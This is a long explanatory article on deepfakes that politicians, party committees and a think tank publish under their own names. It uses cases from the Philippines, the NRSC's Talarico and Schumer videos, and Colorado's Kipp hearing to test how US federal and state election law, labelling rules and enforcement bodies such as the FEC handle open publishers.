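# Deepfakes published openly by politicians and officials: which rules hold them to account

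## Background: named publishers, and rules written for hidden ones

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Both now appear regularly in politics. Some people publish them from throwaway accounts, so that nobody can confidently identify the source. In open publication, by contrast, a politician, party, campaign or government office posts the material from its own account or runs it in an advertisement that carries its name, and often defends it when critics object. Most people who drafted rules on political deepfakes had hidden publishers in mind, and it is far from clear what those rules can do about deepfakes that are published openly.

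In a US Senate race in Georgia, the campaign of Republican Mike Collins openly ran a deepfake video of Jon Ossoff, the Democrat who held the seat, joking that he had seen a farm only on Instagram. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Collins's spokesperson said the campaign would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics and strategies". Asked by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Ossoff's campaign said it would not use such deepfakes of its opponents.

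Writers use "deepfake" to mean anything from non-consensual sexual images to all output from generative models. In *Generative Propaganda*, a study of political AI use in Taiwan and India, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for hostile material whose artificial origin is hidden. The definition above is wider and includes flattering or openly labelled fakes, because these can still be realistic and show something that never happened. It leaves out cartoons and invented characters, which count only as synthetic media.

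### Making, commissioning and resharing

A politician can make synthetic media, pay an outside firm to make it, or repost a stranger's work. Daepp and colleagues found, for example, that campaign teams in India commissioned holiday greetings in a candidate's synthetic voice. Whoever makes or commissions a video knows it is synthetic, but someone who reposts one may not, and a Philippine case from June 2025 shows how important that difference is.

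In February 2025 the Philippine House of Representatives impeached Vice President Sara Duterte on charges that included graft and an alleged plot to assassinate President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, her former running mate. On 10 June the Senate convened to try her and immediately sent the case back to the House. Four days later Ay Grabe, a Facebook page devoted to AI-made content, posted an AI-generated street interview in which schoolboys called the case politically motivated and asked why the vice president was the only target. In *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED*, the Philippine fact-checkers at VERA Files (2025) found a watermark from Google's video generator Veo on the clip. The original post also carried the hashtag #AI and an AI label (a notice on or beside the material saying that AI made or altered it) from Meta, Facebook's owner.

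Senator Ronald dela Rosa, an ally of Duterte, reposted the clip on 15 June and praised the boys for understanding events better than their elders. The vice president's brother Sebastian, the mayor of Davao, offered it as proof that "liberals" had lost the young. By 18 June the reuploads had 8.6 million views in total. Taipei Times (2025) reported that when dela Rosa was told the boys were AI-generated, he replied, "Even if it's AI... I agree with the point." Sara Duterte saw no problem in sharing an AI video that supported her, as long as nobody turned it into a business. Fortune reported that President Marcos's press officer accused the politicians of sharing disinformation.

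It is uncertain whether dela Rosa knew the video was AI-generated when he shared it. Tsek.ph's *Dela Rosa draws flak over AI video of students*, by another Philippine fact-checking project, infers from his caption that he may not have known. Esguerra, in *Palace scores Bato, Baste for ‘irresponsible’ sharing of AI video*, a state news agency report, says he was among the viewers who believed the clip was real. His knowledge matters under any rule that depends on intent. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the British media regulator Ofcom, repeats the usual distinction that disinformation is deliberate and misinformation is inadvertent, so a person who believes a lie and passes it on commits only the lesser fault. On that test, dela Rosa's post may have been innocent on 15 June. By the time he defended it, he knew the truth, so the defence was not the same kind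 of mistake. Enforcing a rule against knowing deception would require establishing when he learned the truth, which would be unnecessary under a rule about what a senator may publish under his own name.

Two other features of the case recur in later ones. First, the administrator of Ay Grabe, who made the video, stayed anonymous while the senator published it openly, so identifying the maker would not have settled the senator's responsibility. Second, the video was not strictly a deepfake because it used no real person's likeness, so a rule that protects the person depicted would not apply. Such a rule would not apply to a clip from the other side of the dispute either. That clip, made by Bernard Senocip and also viewed millions of times, showed an invented fish seller scolding the Senate for failing to hold the trial. He tagged it as AI on TikTok but not on Facebook.

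### The usual threat model

In security, a "threat model" describes who might attack, how and why, so that defenders can choose defences to fit. In the usual model for political deepfakes, an unknown or foreign actor fabricates a convincing video of a candidate and releases it close to the vote, when there is little time to correct it. The remedies are therefore to detect the fake, trace it to its source, remove it, and warn the people it might deceive.

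The idea that deepfakes would come from hidden outsiders took hold well before deepfakes became common. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects predictions made before that vote, including Senator Marco Rubio's fear that one realistic fake video could throw the country into crisis and a former US cyber commander's view that deepfakes were "potentially an existential threat". One group of researchers did warn in 2020 that any political actor might use a deepfake to discredit an opponent, but the idea of the hidden outsider persisted.

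Some real incidents do fit this pattern. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win. That month, a deepfake also showed George Freeman, a Conservative member of the UK Parliament, announcing his defection to the rival party Reform UK. Freeman said in The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026) that somebody unknown, "from the comfort of their own anonymity", could destroy a career in 15 seconds.

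The UK Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance and oversees elections, built its 2026 detection scheme around cases like these. The pilot ran from April to June, around the elections of 7 May in England, Scotland and Wales. Software scanned social media for audio and video that either misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates, and an analyst reviewed every item it flagged. The Commission said at the launch that it would work with the candidates affected and could refer serious material to the police. It could also ask a platform to take a post down, but would not remove anything itself.

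The results came out in October. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Human reviewers judged ten of those "really quite misleading", and the commission referred them to platforms or the police. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, wants the finished system to warn a candidate within three hours of a fake appearing, because fakes take roughly that long to go viral. He called the approach "perpetrator neutral". The commission does not wait to find the culprit, because that would take weeks or months, usually until long after the vote.

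That is a sensible way round the attribution problem when the culprit is hidden. When a party posts a deepfake on its official account, the publisher is already known, but knowing it helps very little. If the software flags the clip, a warning would tell the candidate it attacks nothing new, since the candidate probably also knows who published it. A referral to the police helps only if the party has committed an offence, and a removal request only if the platform's rules forbid the post. In Freeman's case, the police told him that the video met no legal test for a crime, and Meta told him that it breached no guideline. He had no culprit, but even a confession from the maker would have changed neither answer.

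Rangarajan said that arbitrating between candidates' rival claims is not the commission's job. This also makes it hard for a regulator to act when a party fabricates a rival's words, because the party will usually present them as a fair summary of what the rival thinks. The commission is concerned with fakes that undermine the running of the election itself, such as the false withdrawal in Ireland.

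Detection still matters when the publisher is named, because a party may put its name to a video without disclosing that it used AI. But then there is somebody to question, and the person depicted can deny having said the words. The latest British decision concerned a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, which several members of the House of Lords called for at the end of November 2026. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported that the government refused on the grounds that nobody has a "reliable" way of telling what is real online. This objection has some force against a general ban, which would also have to cover anonymous posts, but much less against a rule for parties and candidates that publish under their own names.

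### What researchers found when they looked

Fact-checkers had already noticed that much misleading information comes from named people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told Parliament that ordinary spin and false narratives, not sophisticated deepfakes, had defined the 2024 general election campaign. It said the false narratives had circulated on social media until political figures themselves spread them.

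*Generative Propaganda* gives the fullest account of the mismatch between what defenders feared and what they encountered. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in 55 sessions totaling 64 hours. In Taiwan, in the weeks around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. In India, just after the 2024 national election, they also interviewed consultants, influencers and advertisers who make political content. The lead researcher developed the coding categories from a fifth of the interviews, then coded all of them herself.

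Defenders in both places had prepared for hostile, deceptive fakes of candidates and events with training, detection tools and fact-checking coalitions, but they saw few. They saw many "soft fakes", which are flattering and obviously artificial, such as the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper. They also saw "deep roasts", which mock a candidate just as obviously, and "auth fakes", in which a candidate approves a synthetic version of himself, for example to deliver a speech in another language. Creators in India mostly wanted to persuade, which does not require that anyone believe the picture. One consultant said of a campaign image, "We purposefully made it more cartoony."

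According to Daepp and colleagues, fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation held back people with a lasting identity, such as campaigns and established influencers, but not anonymous networks or operators abroad, who flooded discussion in Taiwan with machine-varied posts. Named publishers should therefore be easier to deter. But the deterrent Daepp and colleagues describe was a real legal risk. In India it was the risk of defamation charges, and in Taiwan an election law that threatens prison for distributing deepfakes of candidates probably played a role. Where no such rule applies, or nobody enforces it, named publishers may risk little, as dela Rosa's unembarrassed reply suggests.

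The interviews have limits. Most participants were experts, and they gave impressions rather than counts. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so its account of creators' motives is based only on India.

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, from Purdue University in the United States, holds cases from 2017 onwards. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) introduced it in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. The team starts from news reports and English-language posts about prominent fakes and follows the links from them. Coders then record by hand who made each item, who shared it, whether the sharer presented it as real, and its apparent purpose, from satire to reputational damage. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election by realism and by attitude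 to the subject.

| Type | Description | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Realistic, negative | 11.6% |
| Glowfake | Realistic, positive | 10.1% |
| Foefake | Unrealistic, negative | 34.8% |
| Fanfake | Unrealistic, positive | 43.5% |

The percentages fit 69 items better than 70, which would mean eight darkfakes. The sample supports the claim that most of the fakes that attracted notice were not realistic, which is slightly weaker than Wack and colleagues' conclusion that most political deepfakes do not aim to mislead. The database misses any forgery good enough to escape notice, whereas the University of Washington's measurement of campaign content starts from the campaigns. Walker and colleagues also concede that coding a fake's purpose takes inference. Under the strict definition, only the realistic items, about a fifth, could be deepfakes.

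The database has kept growing. *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025. Wack and colleagues also observed that, by then, officials of both main US parties, at every level of government, were publishing deepfakes of all four types. In the race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's team openly published a realistic smear of his opponent Zohran Mamdani, an example of the second-rarest and second-most-feared type.

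### Four kinds of rule, four questions

Four kinds of rule might apply to such a publisher. Courts and election authorities enforce electoral law, the statutes and regulations on campaigns. It may ban certain deepfakes of candidates or require an AI label, sometimes only during a pre-election window of a set number of days before the vote. A satire exemption may lift or soften the rule for parody and evidently artistic work. A conduct code is a legislature's own rules on its members' behaviour, which the legislature or a body it appoints enforces.

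Platform rules are the terms that companies such as Meta set for their users and advertisers. They may treat paid advertisements differently from organic posts, which nobody has paid to distribute. A party pledge is a voluntary agreement by parties to limit or label their use of synthetic media.

These rules differ widely, but four questions allow a comparison: whether the rule covered the publisher and the material, who could enforce it and who did, whether they acted before or after the vote, and what the consequence was. The consequence may be removal of the material, a fine, loss of office, an apology or nothing.

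In an invented example, the Harbour Party posts a 20-second video on its own account nine days before an election. In it, Erik Lind, who leads the rival Meadow Party, appears to promise to close a regional hospital. Lind never said it. Small grey letters in one corner read "AI". The Harbour leader, a member of parliament, reshares the video, and the party keeps it up, arguing that Lind's budget would close the hospital anyway.

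For 30 days before a vote, the country's electoral law forbids deepfakes of candidates that lack a clear AI label, so the only dispute is whether the grey letters count as one. Parliament's code of conduct binds the leader but not the party's account. The platform requires labels on political advertisements, but this was an unpaid post. The party signed a pledge that exempts satire, and it now calls the video satire.

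Lind complains to the election authority that same evening. The speaker of parliament could act against the leader but does not, and only rival parties and newspapers police the pledge. The authority rules against the Harbour Party 16 days later, a week after the vote, and imposes a fine that would buy one newspaper advertisement. Two million people have seen the video. Electoral law succeeds on scope and enforcer, since it applies to the video and the authority enforces it, but the timing and consequence make the fine look more like a modest fee for publishing the video.

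The eight real cases below date from 2020 to December 2026 and come from the United States, the Netherlands, Spain, Hungary, Brazil and Germany. Each has a named publisher and a documented response, sometimes a refusal to act, and each tests a different rule or a different way of enforcing one. The publishers are on both the left and the right, but most are conservatives or nationalists. Requiring a documented response biases the selection towards fakes that drew a complaint. The cases can therefore show how a rule works on an open publisher, but not how often politicians publish such material or which side does it more.

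## The Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico, and US federal election law

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, posted an 85-second video on its X account. It appeared to show James Talarico, a Texas state representative who had won the Democratic nomination for the Senate a week earlier, standing before a Texas flag and reading his old social media posts aloud with great satisfaction. Talarico had written the posts but did not film the video.

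### Real posts, invented remarks

The NRSC published a transcript, which makes it easy to separate Talarico's words from the committee's. In posts from 2021, Talarico called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country, celebrated the pronouns on his office's business cards and wrote that in his faith "God is non-binary". In a 2013 post, he recalled being the only teenage boy at a 2004 march held by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care. The posts are genuine, but between them the synthetic Talarico adds praise for what he wrote. He says "So true, so true" after the line about white men, calls another post touching and remarks that he should have been a preacher. CNN's Daniel Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, found no evidence that the real Talarico had ever praised the posts in this way.

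The video also left out the context of the line about white men. Talarico wrote it after a series of mass shootings against minorities, according to *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start. They were then smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the fake Talarico spoke, and returned to the larger size for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label the first time he watched the video. He thought the face and voice were very good, despite a slight mismatch between sound and picture, and doubted that most people would immediately know the video was fake. Most people scrolling through X probably missed the label too.

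The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, said Democrats were "panicking" at hearing Talarico's own words. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that it had only visualised real statements, "within all legal and ethical parameters", but had no comment on the added remarks. That defence covers the posts but not the remarks added between them, which made Talarico appear to gloat in 2026 over what he had written years before.

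Talarico's campaign gave a political answer. It first complained of "stale attacks" and did not mention AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Its spokesman later accused Republicans of making deepfakes to mislead Texans. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that the committee should take the video down immediately. He thought its faint watermark was closer to an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency.

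### The Schumer precedent

The committee had used the same defence five months earlier. On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a federal government shutdown, it released a 30-second ad in which an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the sentence "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to the politics site Punchbowl News, which published only the text. According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), he then explained that Democrats had expected the dispute to be about health care and had prepared for it, which the ad left out. The NRSC transcript ends with a narrator claiming that the shutdown is making things worse across America and that Democrats "love it".

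A transparent committee logo and the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in a corner of the video, and YouTube displayed a notice that it contained altered or synthetic content. In an Associated Press report published by the AJC (2025), Rodriguez said that video let voters "see and hear" Schumer's words. The committee had added a closing shot of Schumer with a wide grin, according to the same report. Farid objected that anyone who only wanted to use the quotation could have printed it over a photograph. Some reporters at right-leaning publications were also uneasy, and one who followed the committee's AI advertising wrote that the committee had never before gone as far as a fake video of an opponent. Rodriguez replied on X, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose."

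The Talarico video therefore went further than the committee's deepfake of Schumer, which paired a real sentence with an invented expression. The Talarico deepfake also included invented sentences.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns seem to be moving from covert to open use of synthetic media, perhaps because covert use made them look dishonest when it was discovered. Dale's examples of covert use include fake images of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed with real ones in 2023. In 2024 a consultant working for another presidential candidate, Dean Phillips, commissioned robocalls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone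 services, fined the consultant $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, not for imitating Biden's voice. Federal election law also focuses on disguise, so it would be hard to use against the NRSC, which published its video openly.

### What counts as fraudulent misrepresentation

The closest federal provision is section 30124 of title 52, part of the Federal Election Campaign Act. Congress enacted it in 1976 and widened it in 2002. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), contains two prohibitions:

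- **Damaging impersonation.** A candidate for federal office, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not fraudulently misrepresent himself, or an organisation he controls, as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them.
- **Fraudulent fundraising.** Nobody at all may fraudulently pose as acting for a candidate or party in order to solicit money.

The ban on damaging impersonation does not cover the Talarico video unless the NRSC, which is a party committee and not a candidate, acted as a candidate's agent. A complainant could try to prove that it had, but the Republicans had not yet chosen their nominee. The complainant would also have to show that the committee had posed as Talarico's campaign, but the video carried the NRSC's logo, appeared on its account and came with its press release. Viewers could hardly mistake who was attacking Talarico, though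 they might easily be wrong about what he had said.

The fundraising ban does apply to party committees, but the transcript contains no request for money. To violate the ban, the committee would also have had to pretend to act for somebody else. Under both prohibitions, the fraud is the speaker's false claim to authority, so an advertisement that truthfully identifies its sponsor will usually fall outside them, even if its pictures are false.

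Older complaints show the kind of conduct Congress had in mind. In one California case, the FEC (the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the act) dealt with a letter sent to Democratic households on the letterhead of an "East Bay Democratic Committee". The letter urged Democrats not to vote for their party's candidate. It bore a false address and the name of George Miller, a Democratic congressman who denied any involvement. Nothing on it identified who had paid for it, so the publisher was hidden, as in the usual threat model for deepfakes.

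Attacks in an opponent's voice are not new either. The campaign of Larry LaRocco, a Democratic congressman from Idaho, complained to the FEC (1992) about a mailing in which "Congressman Larry LaRocco" promised to think of the reader while having lunch with his favourite lobbyist. The respondents included the Republican committee for House races, the NRSC's counterpart. In its analysis, the commission treated intent to deceive as essential to a violation.

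James Trainor and Allen Dickerson, then two of the FEC's Republican commissioners, wrote in April 2025 that a clear statement of who paid for and authorised a message can defeat an inference of intent to deceive. Their *Statement of Reasons*, which is not a ruling of the whole commission, concerned robocalls that used a recording of Trump's voice to raise money for an independent group. The commission's lawyers had recommended finding reason to believe that the group had broken the fundraising ban, but Trainor and Dickerson disagreed, noting that the calls had named the group. They acknowledged that a disclaimer alone is not enough if the message as a whole is designed to make people of ordinary prudence believe that the sender represents the candidate.

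That limit offers little help to Talarico. It concerns messages that deceive people about whom the sender represents, and nobody has suggested that the NRSC wanted voters to think it represented him. Farid's complaint that the AI label was too faint is a separate matter from who sponsored the video. It concerns whether viewers knew the footage was synthetic, which section 30124 does not address.

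### The commission's answer in 2024

Public Citizen had tried to close this gap before either video existed. In July 2023 it petitioned the FEC for a rule applying the impersonation ban to candidates who "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates" through deliberately false AI content, unless the communication carried a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Under the statute a candidate must misrepresent *himself* as acting for an opponent, but under the petition it would be enough to misrepresent *the opponent*. One argument for the change is that whoever makes a deepfake of a candidate speak is in a sense speaking in the candidate's name. But on that reading the existing law would also cover a great deal of ordinary misquotation, and Public Citizen conceded the law's "limitations and narrow reach".

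The commission received more than 2,000 comments and declined to start a rulemaking in September 2024. It reasoned in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the statute is already "technology neutral", so it could apply the law to AI case by case. It instead issued an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024). The rule confirms that a person can commit the specified fraud with AI as well as with forged signatures or altered documents, and that the legal question is whether the person fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party. The rule states that it does not bind the commission or the public.

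In practice, "technology neutral" meant that a deepfake gets the same treatment as a letter, and a letter openly signed by the NRSC would be lawful under this section. The American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* reports that the commission approved the interpretive rule by five votes to one, and that its chairman warned the press against reading a new prohibition into it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* concluded from the discussion that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to go further.

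Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), two Democratic commissioners who supported the rule, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* and looked to Congress for the rest. They wrote that a rogue actor would probably ignore a disclaimer requirement, while a candidate's campaign running a negative ad would be likely to obey it. A labelling rule could therefore most easily control publishers who already put their names on their work, yet no federal labelling rule applies to them.

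### An agency that could not vote

Even a clear violation would have gone unpunished in March 2026. The six-seat FEC needs at least four commissioners to issue an advisory opinion or approve an enforcement action. It lost that number when Dickerson resigned on 30 April 2025, the day after he and Trainor signed their statement. Trainor left in October, and according to the LobbyComply Blog only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained.

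Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, explains that the law stays in force while the FEC lacks a quorum and that the commission can enforce it later, once the quorum is restored. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Both points matter only for conduct that the law forbids, and even then the delay can be long. Senate Majority PAC, a group that supports Democratic candidates, sued the FEC in 2026 for failing to act on a complaint, and the commission answered in April with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

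President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until 1 December, after the midterm elections. By then the backlog exceeded 300 cases, and almost a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for bringing an action, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December that the full Senate was due to vote that evening.

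Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party. Enforcement takes four votes, so a single objection would then stop a case. In the FEC's *MUR #6802*, a complaint that the House Republican committee had committed fraudulent misrepresentation while raising money, the commissioners split 2–2 and so took no action.

### Who paid, and what a station must carry

Under federal law, as Trainor and Dickerson summarise it, a political committee that pays for general public political advertising must state who paid for it and whether a candidate authorised it. If no candidate did, the notice must say so and give the payer's address, telephone number or website, clearly and conspicuously. It is less certain how far these rules extend to ordinary social media posts. In the Campaign Legal Center's *Who paid for Republican Rep. Madison Cawthorn's 'spiritual battle' video?*, a lawyer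 at the watchdog group recalled that the FEC had split 3–3 on whether posts need the same notices as a candidate's own website.

The uncertainty hardly matters for the Talarico video. A "paid for by" notice identifies who is responsible for an ad, which voters already knew in this case. Even a very prominent notice would not have to disclose that the footage was synthetic.

Federal law also gives candidates' own television advertisements more protection than those of party committees and outside groups. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a broadcaster may not censor an advertisement from a legally qualified candidate and must run it as delivered, even if the station's managers believe it is false. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that nobody can therefore sue the station for libel over the contents. These rules cover advertisements from candidates and their authorised committees in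 which the candidate's own voice or picture appears. They do not cover independent advertisements from party committees such as the NRSC, or from outside groups. Stations may refuse those, and they risk a libel suit over any they accept.

If the NRSC had bought television time for its video, a Texas station could have turned it down or insisted on a larger label. But if a rival candidate had bought time for the same video and added his spoken approval, the station could not have altered it. Section 315 did not apply to the video online, because X is not a broadcaster and sets its own rules.

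On 25 July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule requiring broadcasters and some other licensees to tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-generated content and to record this in their public files. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became the commission's chairman in January 2025. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), there was still no federal regulation of AI in political messages in late March 2026. If adopted, the rule would have applied to television and radio, so it would not have covered a video on X.

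### Bills that have not become law

Only Congress could change most of this, and it already has suitable drafts. In 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved several bipartisan bills. One, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would forbid any person or committee to knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI media of a federal candidate in order to influence an election. It would avoid both obstacles in section 30124, because it would cover publishers who are not candidates and who do not pretend to be anyone else. Another, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require a disclaimer on political ads made or substantially altered with AI. The NRSC could argue that its small grey letters met that requirement, so whether the law changed anything would depend on its exact wording about the disclaimer's size and duration.

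Neither bill has become law. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, called for national protections in response to the Talarico video, but the day after it appeared, persuading a Republican majority to pass a federal law was no easier than before. Opponents of a federal law object on free-speech grounds, and courts have struck down some state laws on the same grounds. Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, introduced another bill in October 2026, too late to affect that year's campaign. Any bill still pending lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

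### Why the Texas law did not apply

Texas had one of the first and strictest state laws on political deepfakes. Since 2019 the state has banned creating a deepfake video with intent to deceive and having it published within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. The NRSC posted its video 237 days before the general election of 3 November. The next vote was the Republican runoff on 26 May, 76 days after the posting, in which Talarico was not a candidate.

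The law is also limited to state races, Common Dreams reported in a later article on another AI ad against Talarico, which excludes a US Senate race whatever the date. A prosecutor would also have had to prove that the committee intended to deceive, even though it had labelled the video, if only faintly, and had announced the use of AI in a press release.

A law that covers only the 30 days before an election can address last-minute forgeries, but it is poorly suited to a party that publishes a video early to define an opponent and keeps it online. Texas legislators saw this weakness and introduced bills to remove the 30-day limit and to require disclosure on paid political content made with AI. In 2025, the Texas House passed a disclosure bill by Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the chamber, over objections that people could be jailed for sharing memes. The bill died in the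 state Senate. The legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it could not have changed the law between the video's release and the election without a special session.

### The rest of the campaign

With no legal penalty, the remaining deterrent was embarrassment, which proved weak. Dale observed that the NRSC sees little downside in deepfakes, since outrage and news coverage bring an ad more viewers. By late March, Reuters had counted the video among three recent deepfake ads from national Republicans, while the Democrats' national committees had not done the same. Campaigns within Texas also used deepfakes. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, ran an ad in the Republican primary showing Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, with small print at the end calling some of the footage satire. Cornyn's campaign showed another rival, Wesley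 Hunt, holding a Pomeranian as a "show dog", with no AI disclosure.

Paxton won the nomination, and the ads against Talarico continued. PolitiFact (2026) examined a set of ads that an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted in June. Talarico's spokesman again said that his opponents were distorting the candidate's likeness because they could not win on the facts.

The best available figure for spending comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. According to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, the group estimated that campaigns had spent over $137 million on ads generated or enhanced with AI in the 2026 cycle, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) gives the same total for 220 ads, or roughly $620,000 each, up to 11 October, which leaves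 out the last three weeks before the vote. The figure is good evidence of rapid growth, but it does not measure deepfakes, because an ad "enhanced" with AI may contain nothing false about anyone, and a video that a committee posts on its own account may cost almost nothing to distribute.

Talarico's campaign tried to benefit from the imbalance. In one ad he walked through a warehouse of television sets playing the AI attacks on him and told viewers that he did not need AI, because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another ad, about data centres, carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI", which no law required.

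## The Colorado case over a deepfake of Cathy Kipp, and US state laws

Colorado has the kind of law that might have helped Talarico. It binds organisations as well as candidates, covers federal races, and sets the wording and size of the AI label. The first complaint to reach a hearing under it concerned a video of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator from Fort Collins. The hearing officer found that the publisher's label broke the rules but dismissed the complaint.

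### The cashier video

The video came from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank and a leading opponent of Proposition NN. The measure is on the November 2026 ballot and would let Colorado keep tax revenue it would otherwise refund, and spend it on schools. Kipp sponsored the bill that put the measure before voters. According to CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video*, the institute was responding to a Senate debate in April, when Republicans called the plan a tax increase and Kipp disagreed.

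In the 45-second video, an AI-generated Kipp works as a grocery cashier and refuses to give a customer their change. She says harshly that management has decided to keep all change to fund education. A narrator then says that Proposition NN "wants to keep your tax refund forever" and asks how that is fair. Wilson (2026), in *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law*, noted that a small line of text, shown for about three seconds, read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

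The institute posted the video in June on several of its own accounts, with its logo. The institute is a think tank, not a party or a campaign, so the case falls just outside the strict meaning of open publication. But a party that posted the same video would have faced the same rule and could have raised the same defence.

Kipp complained to the Colorado secretary of state, whose office runs the state's elections, on 5 August. That was the first day on which the law applied, 90 days before the vote. She had co-sponsored the law in 2024 as a member of the state House. In a statement, she called it "disturbing and wrong" to use a deepfake of someone without their consent, but the law only requires deepfakes to be labelled.

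### What Colorado requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) applies in the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. During those periods, it prohibits anyone from publishing or displaying a deepfake of a candidate to that candidate's voters if they know, or recklessly ignore, that the candidate did not say or do what it shows. Candidates include people already in office and anyone seeking federal office in Colorado.

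The ban does not apply if the video carries a label stating that it "has been edited" and that it shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The label must be at least as large as any other text on the screen. The file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, must repeat the label and record which tool made the deepfake and when.

Anyone may complain to the secretary of state. For a missing or defective label, a hearing officer must impose a fine of at least $100, or at least 10% of what the publisher spent promoting the video, and may go higher if many people saw it. The depicted candidate may also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the video, and the court must hear such a request as soon as it practically can. In court, the candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

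A state regulation, the Colorado Code of Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2025), makes it easier to prove that AI was involved. Once officials decide that a complaint alleges a potential violation, they presume that AI made or altered the video unless the respondent gives substantial evidence of how it was produced. This avoids much of the detection problem that British ministers cited when they refused a ban. It works only if officials can identify a respondent, so it is far more useful against a think tank or a party than against an anonymous account.

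### The ruling

The secretary of state's office decided on 19 August to investigate, and in September its Elections Division took up the case against the institute. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) presented the dispute as precedent-setting, although the parties argued it before a hearing officer, Macon Cowles, not a judge.

Cowles agreed with the division that the label was inadequate because it was smaller than the other text and visible for only about three seconds. But the law exempts satire and parody without defining either, so he had to decide whether the video qualified. According to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), the division argued that the video was express political advocacy and did not parody any identifiable statement or action of Kipp's. David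 Lane, the institute's lawyer, countered that no reasonable person would mistake the scene for a real event. Cowles ruled for the institute, and Kipp cannot refile the complaint.

The division's argument about advocacy was weak, because much satire advocates something. Its argument about parody was better, because parody normally imitates something its target has done, and the scene at the till was invented. Still, the scene exaggerated a position that Kipp really had taken, and few viewers would believe that a senator was working in a supermarket and withholding change. Cowles's decision seems reasonable for this video, but it also means that a publisher who can later establish that a video is satire does not need to have labelled it adequately.

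Focal News reported the dismissal on 25 November, 22 days after voters approved Proposition NN, so any harm the video did to the measure was not enough to defeat it. The institute was still showing the video on its public pages in late August, nearly three weeks after the complaint. If Kipp had won, the fine could have been as low as $100, unless the institute had spent money on promotion.

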